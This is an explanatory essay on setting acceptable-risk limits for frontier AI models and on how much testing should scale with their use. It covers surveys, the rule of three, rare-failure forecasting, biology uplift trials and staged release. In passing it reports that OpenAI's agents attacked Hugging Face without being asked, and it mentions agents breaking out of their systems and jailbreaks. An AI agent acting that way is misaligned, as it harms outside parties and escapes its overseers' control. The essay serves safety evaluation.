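| When people can use the model | Now | In six months |
| New medical treatments | Several arrive a year earlier | No change |
| Yearly chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the answers showed that most people would accept the wait to get the lower risk. Specialists would then have to work out what testing could support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If they expected 100 serious attempts to misuse the model each year, and thought that 1 in 10 attempts would succeed if the model helped, the largest acceptable rate of dangerous help, p, would be given by

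100 × p × 1/10 = 1/10,000

so p = 1/100,000. By the rule of three, testers would need 300,000 clean, independent trials to be 95% confident of staying below that rate. To be 99% confident, they would need about 460,000.

The public supplied one of the numbers here, and specialists supplied most of the rest. If the specialists had underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of 10, the test would need to be 10 times as large, and a public survey could not have revealed the mistake. Choosing the level of confidence is partly a question of values, so a survey could cover that too.

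### Can the public judge rare catastrophes?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics on accidents and spending to infer which risks society already accepted, though people haven't necessarily agreed to the risks they live with. He concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and would accept more risk from activities they found more beneficial. Their answers also depended on other qualities of a risk, such as whether people chose it, understood it and could control it. The sample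 was small and unrepresentative, but the study showed that people can give usable answers about acceptable risk.

Other research from the same group gave sceptics some support by finding that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from common diseases such as diabetes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people who picture a terrible outcome often ignore how unlikely it is, so governments should rely more on experts and cost-benefit analysis. Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's co-authors, had already offered a different explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987), which attributed much of the disagreement between experts and the public to values. Experts mostly meant expected deaths when they rated a risk, while the public also cared about dread, unfamiliarity and the potential for catastrophe.

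Both of them have a point. A choice experiment helps by telling people the probability instead of asking them to guess it. Someone who wildly overestimates the danger of AI can still say whether a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth six months' delay. But many people will treat 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as much the same. Researchers can test for this by showing different people different risks. The FDA's planned questionnaire did so, with a highest risk of death of 10% for some people and 15% for others. If the answers hardly change when the risk becomes 100 times smaller, the regulator shouldn't use them to set a precise limit.

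The case for leaving estimates to experts is also weaker for AI than for tornadoes, because tornado experts have a century of deaths to count. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, some estimates were so high that the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

### Survey answers shift with wording

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction had the least in every demographic group. A survey that opened with children's safety might therefore produce a stricter limit than one that opened with extinction, even if both then asked the same question about risk.

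Organisations that pay for surveys often want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules on AI, and a developer could just as easily commission a survey that focused on cancer cures and barely mentioned epidemics.

Experts' limits also depend on framing, as the different baselines in companies' safety policies show. In a survey, though, researchers can measure the effect by giving different versions to random groups. If one version implies a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 20,000, the regulator has a useful estimate. If the limits differ by a factor of 1,000, the public has no settled view, and the regulator should probably hold a citizens' assembly before relying on any number. The regulator could also publish the questions in advance and invite both developers and their critics to object.

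### Consent on behalf of other people

A patient who accepts a risky implant mainly endangers herself, but a model's risks also fall on people in other countries and people who aren't born yet.

This makes the FDA's rule about minorities unsuitable for AI. Suppose a fifth of the population would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of some disaster, three-fifths would accept 1 in 100,000, and the last fifth only 1 in 10 million. If an operation carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the first group could have it and everyone else could refuse. But with a frontier model, everyone faces the same release. A regulator that followed the median person would set the limit at 1 in 100,000, while one that wanted at least 90% of people to find the risk acceptable would have to choose 1 in 10 million. The survey can't show which limit is fair, so an elected government should make that choice openly.

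Researchers can include foreigners by running the same survey in 20 countries. Getting a regulator to act on the results is harder, since an American regulator answers to American voters and may ignore them. Researchers can't survey future generations, but an AI regulator could appoint someone to speak for their interests, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner. The regulator could also set a stricter limit for irreversible harms, such as extinction, than for harms from which society would recover.

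None of this amounts to consent in the medical sense. But a developer that sets its own limit doesn't have consent from the people who bear the risk either, and it knows less about what they would accept.

### Evidence that the public can't see

Some test results have to stay secret because they could help attackers, so members of the public can't check whether a particular model stays within the limit they have chosen.

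Members of the public don't need to see the secret test results to choose the limit. They can understand the question about the epidemic without any details of the pathogen, just as the FDA's patients could weigh a 1% chance of death without reading surgical records. Someone they trust must then compare the results with the limit, which is a serious weakness if only the developer and an agency that wants to use the model have access. A government could give a few members of the public security clearances so that they could watch the assessment and report whether the assessors had applied the agreed limit.

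## How testing should grow with the number of people exposed

Once a government has chosen how much risk it will accept, testers still have to work out whether a model with 100 million users needs more testing than one with a million. That depends on whether the limit applies to each person's risk or to the total harm.

### Four rules

Suppose a model reaches N people and has the same small chance of seriously harming each of them in a year. Testers run n independent trials, each equivalent to one person's use for a year, and see no harm. By the rule of three, each person's yearly chance of serious harm is probably below 3/n.

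If the government limits each person's risk to r, then 3/n must be no higher than r, which gives

n = 3/r

The required number of trials no longer depends on N, the number of users. For a limit of 1 in a million, testers need 3 million trials without a failure, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

The government could instead limit the expected number of victims to V. The model could harm up to N × 3/n people, so

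n = 3N/V

and a model with 100 times as many users needs 100 times as many trials.

An economist might prefer to minimise the combined cost of testing and harm. If each trial costs c, and k is three times the cost of one injury (because the risk could be as high as 3/n), the total is

cn + kN/n

One more trial costs c and reduces the expected cost of harm by about kN/n². Testing should stop when those two amounts are equal, at

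n = √(kN/c)

A hundredfold increase in the number of people exposed then needs only ten times the testing. For example, suppose a trial costs $1 and an injury costs society $3 million. For a million people, testers should run 3 million trials, which leaves at most one expected injury. For 100 million people, they should run 30 million trials, which leaves at most 10. The larger population has more injuries in total, but each person's risk is a tenth as large.

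Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, found the same square-root pattern for clinical trials. Doctors try a treatment on some of the N patients who have a disease, then give everyone else whichever treatment looks better. A larger trial makes a wrong choice less likely, but it may also give more patients the worse treatment. In one example, the standard treatment works half the time and nobody knows how well the new one works. If 100 patients have the disease, the best trial includes 9 of them. For large populations in this example, the best trial size is approximately √N, so 10,000 patients would need a trial of about 100.

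Some governments want large disasters to be much rarer than small ones, even after allowing for the number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a Dutch guideline for chemical plants and similar sites. The yearly chance of an accident that kills D or more people should be no higher than 1/(1,000 × D²). That is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths. Imagine an AI system that controls a dam, where one failure could kill all N people living below it. If each trial is equivalent to a year of running the dam, then 3/n must be no higher than 1/(1,000 × N²), so

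n = 3,000 × N²

and a hundredfold increase in N needs 10,000 times the testing.

To compare the rules, the table assumes that each one requires 3 million trials for a million people.

| What the government wants to limit | n grows with | Trials for 1 million people | Trials for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | Nothing | 3 million | 3 million |
| Total cost of testing and harm | √N | 3 million | 30 million |
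| Expected number of victims | N | 3 million | 300 million |
| Large disasters, as in the Dutch guideline | N² | 3 million | 30 billion |

### Which rule to use

A limit on each person's risk is fair in one sense, because nobody has to bear an unusually large risk for other people's benefit. But it doesn't limit the total number of victims.

A limit on victims fixes that, but the total it allows depends on how many companies share the market. With a limit of one victim per model, the government tolerates one victim if 100 million people all use the same model, but 100 victims if those people are split equally among 100 models. To prevent this, the government would have to set a national total and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided their target among an aircraft's possible failures. A limit on victims also ignores the benefits of a popular model, which probably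 grow with the number of users too.

Minimising total cost requires putting a price on injuries, and the simple formula leaves out the cost of delay. If every trial holds back a useful model, the loss grows with the number of people waiting for it. With a delay cost of b per person per trial, the formula becomes

n = √(kN/(c + bN))

For a very popular model, bN is much larger than c, so N cancels and n levels off at √(k/b). A developer could use this to argue that testing need not keep increasing for its most popular models. But testers can run thousands of trials at once, so one more may cause almost no delay, which weakens the argument.

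How much extra weight to give large disasters is a political choice, and the Netherlands has chosen differently for different hazards. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch rules for industrial hazards penalise large accidents heavily, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch public-safety institute NIPV, a new environment law no longer prescribes the calculation used in the industrial guideline, though authorities must still consider the chance of an accident that kills 10 or more people.

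The Delft textbook describes a sensible compromise, which is to calculate several limits and apply the strictest. In its flood protection example, the limit on each person's risk is the strictest in small areas where a flood might kill fewer than 10 people, and the limit on large disasters is the strictest where many more could die. An AI regulator could do the same. A model that sometimes gives bad medical advice would mostly have to meet the limit on each person's risk, while one that could help start an epidemic would have to meet a much stricter limit on disasters.

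### How strong the evidence should be

Drug regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones, using American data on how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, it was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

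*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and argues that a drug for 100,000 people needs a larger trial than one for 10,000. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* adds that the threshold should also become stricter as the population grows. In its main example, a treatment for fewer than 3,000 patients should have no trial, because doctors already expect it to work and a trial would cost at least $1 million.

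The same reasoning applies to the 5% in the rule of three, which is the chance that a model exactly at the risk limit would still pass. If a regulator accepts a chance of α instead, and the limit is p, then

n = −ln(α)/p

With α at 25%, the threshold for pancreatic cancer, testers need about 1.4/p clean trials. At 1.2%, the threshold for prostate cancer, they need about 4.4/p, or roughly three times as many. The choice among the four rules can change the amount of testing by a factor of 10,000, so regulators should spend more time on how much risk to accept than on whether to demand 95% or 99% confidence.

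Isakov and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts from an estimate made before the trial and updates it with the results. The FDA has allowed such methods for medical devices since at least 2010 but offered no similar guidance for drugs until this year, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The first design approach in the draft guidance still keeps the traditional limit on false approvals, as the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment.

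### A billion requests a day

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the models they cover answer billions of requests a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If a model answers a billion requests a day and society will tolerate one severe failure a year, the highest acceptable failure rate is

1/(365 × 1 billion) = 1 in 365 billion

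Testers would need about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. These would take three years if the developer ran them on all the computers that serve the public.

The number of tests needed falls sharply if only some requests are dangerous. Suppose that one request in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon and that the model never fails on the rest. There would then be 365,000 dangerous requests a year, and testers would need only about 1.1 million tests with such requests, all without a failure, which automated testing could reach.

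But testers must know what the dangerous requests look like. That may be possible for weapons, but it is much harder for an AI agent breaking out of its computer system, because this could start during ordinary work. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

### Why testing alone can't show it

Computer scientists ran into this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much we can trust a program that has run for t hours without failing. If we have no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

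t/(t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To have the same chance of a billion hours without failure, the scale of aviation's strictest limit, we would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Other kinds of evidence add only limited confidence. If a team's last n systems all met the target, and we know nothing else about the team, the chance that its next system will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of failing. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would give more confidence, but not dramatically more.

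Fixing a fault might introduce a worse one, and the only way to be confident in the repair is to run the program for a long time again. AI developers face this problem whenever they retrain a model to correct a failure, since the new version may behave differently on requests that the old one handled safely.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report by the research institute RAND, showed that self-driving cars have the same problem. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or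 about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

Road tests are more useful for measuring common accidents than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to compare rates of crashes and injuries. Similarly, AI testers can easily learn whether a model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 requests, but they need other evidence for rare failures that could kill many people.

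### Forecasting rare failures

A tester who sends a dangerous request once and gets a refusal learns little about how often the request would succeed. If 10,000 attempts produce one harmful answer, the request has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such probabilities to predict failures that their tests were too small to show. In many experiments, they calculated the probabilities directly from the model, which is much faster than collecting thousands of answers.

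The researchers then looked at the requests most likely to succeed. The highest chance of success rose in a regular pattern as the number of requests grew, so they could fit a line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it. For example, they used 900 requests to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value.

The method worked for forecasts covering up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. If it held at larger scales, a billion tests might support a forecast about a trillion requests. A billion tests is still a lot, and a forecast that can be wrong by a factor of 10 is weak evidence that a model would stay within a limit of one failure a year.

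The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. A new jailbreak would break both assumptions. The method is therefore most useful for spotting a weakness early. If a forecast shows that a model will probably fail within a week of release, the developer can fix the weakness before that happens.

### Showing that a model lacks an ability

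If a model can't help someone make a virus, it doesn't matter how many people ask it to. Evidence that a model lacks an ability could replace a huge number of safeguard tests. But even a good human-uplift study can leave a lot of doubt about whether the model has the ability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't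 know which group each person was in.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). On these figures, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI had made success more than twice as likely.

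So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Some results suggested that AI helped. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In a Bayesian analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

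This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give most novices a virologist's skills. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, or about the far more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Two of the three developers released new models before the eight-week trial ended, so a regulator that wanted such a trial for every model would always be behind.

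### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also release a model to a small group first and use the results as further evidence. Suppose the model has passed n tests without a failure and the developer will accept at most one expected failure at each stage. By the rule of three, the next stage can have n/3 requests. If none of them fails, the developer has 4n/3 clean results and can make the following stage a third larger than the last.

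Starting from a million clean tests, a developer would need about 48 such stages to reach a trillion. The early stages could take minutes, but at a billion requests a day the last would take about eight months. Staged release still requires a trillion clean results, but it gives the public some benefit from the model while the evidence accumulates and limits the harm if an early stage goes wrong.

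A staged release works only if the developer notices failures before starting the next stage. That is reasonable to expect for bad medical advice that users report within days. But someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it and may not use the weapon for a year, so a first stage with no reported failures could be falsely reassuring about that kind of harm.

### Where the calculations break down

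The four rules assume failures are random, but attackers keep searching for a request that makes the model fail. More users means more people searching, so the risk per request may rise with N instead of staying constant.

Tests are often not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly on all four tries at each, their average fell to 86%.

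If all 16 answers had been independent, the average would have fallen to about 60%. It didn't fall that far because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right on all four tries at the same question 97.5% of the time, so the extra tries revealed very little.

Repeating a safety test can be just as uninformative. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

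1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of times testers repeat each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the repeats. If testers run 100 prompts 300 times each and ρ is 0.9, their 30,000 trials are worth only about 111 independent ones. They would learn much more from 30,000 different prompts.

Changing the wording matters because a model that fails one version of a question often gets the others right. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. A tester who used only those three would have thought the models were nearly perfect. One company's model also may not be a reliable check on another's, since both may fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar problem in 1993 with programs that separate teams had written for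 the same task.

These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with most dangerous abilities. But the difference between answering correctly once and answering correctly every time would matter for any safeguard that has to work on every request.

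Finally, N is often the wrong number to count, because a model can harm people who never use it. A better formula separates the number of dangerous requests a year, A, from the number of people that one failure would harm, D. To keep the expected number of victims below V, testers need

n = 3AD/V

A medical chatbot might get 500 million risky questions a year, with each bad answer harming one person. Multiplying the number of risky requests (A) by the number of victims per failure (D) gives 500 million. A specialised biology model might get only 5,000 risky requests a year, but if one failure could kill a million people, A × D is 5 billion. With the same limit on victims, the biology model needs ten times as much testing as the chatbot, but a regulator that set testing depth by counting users would test the chatbot more thoroughly.
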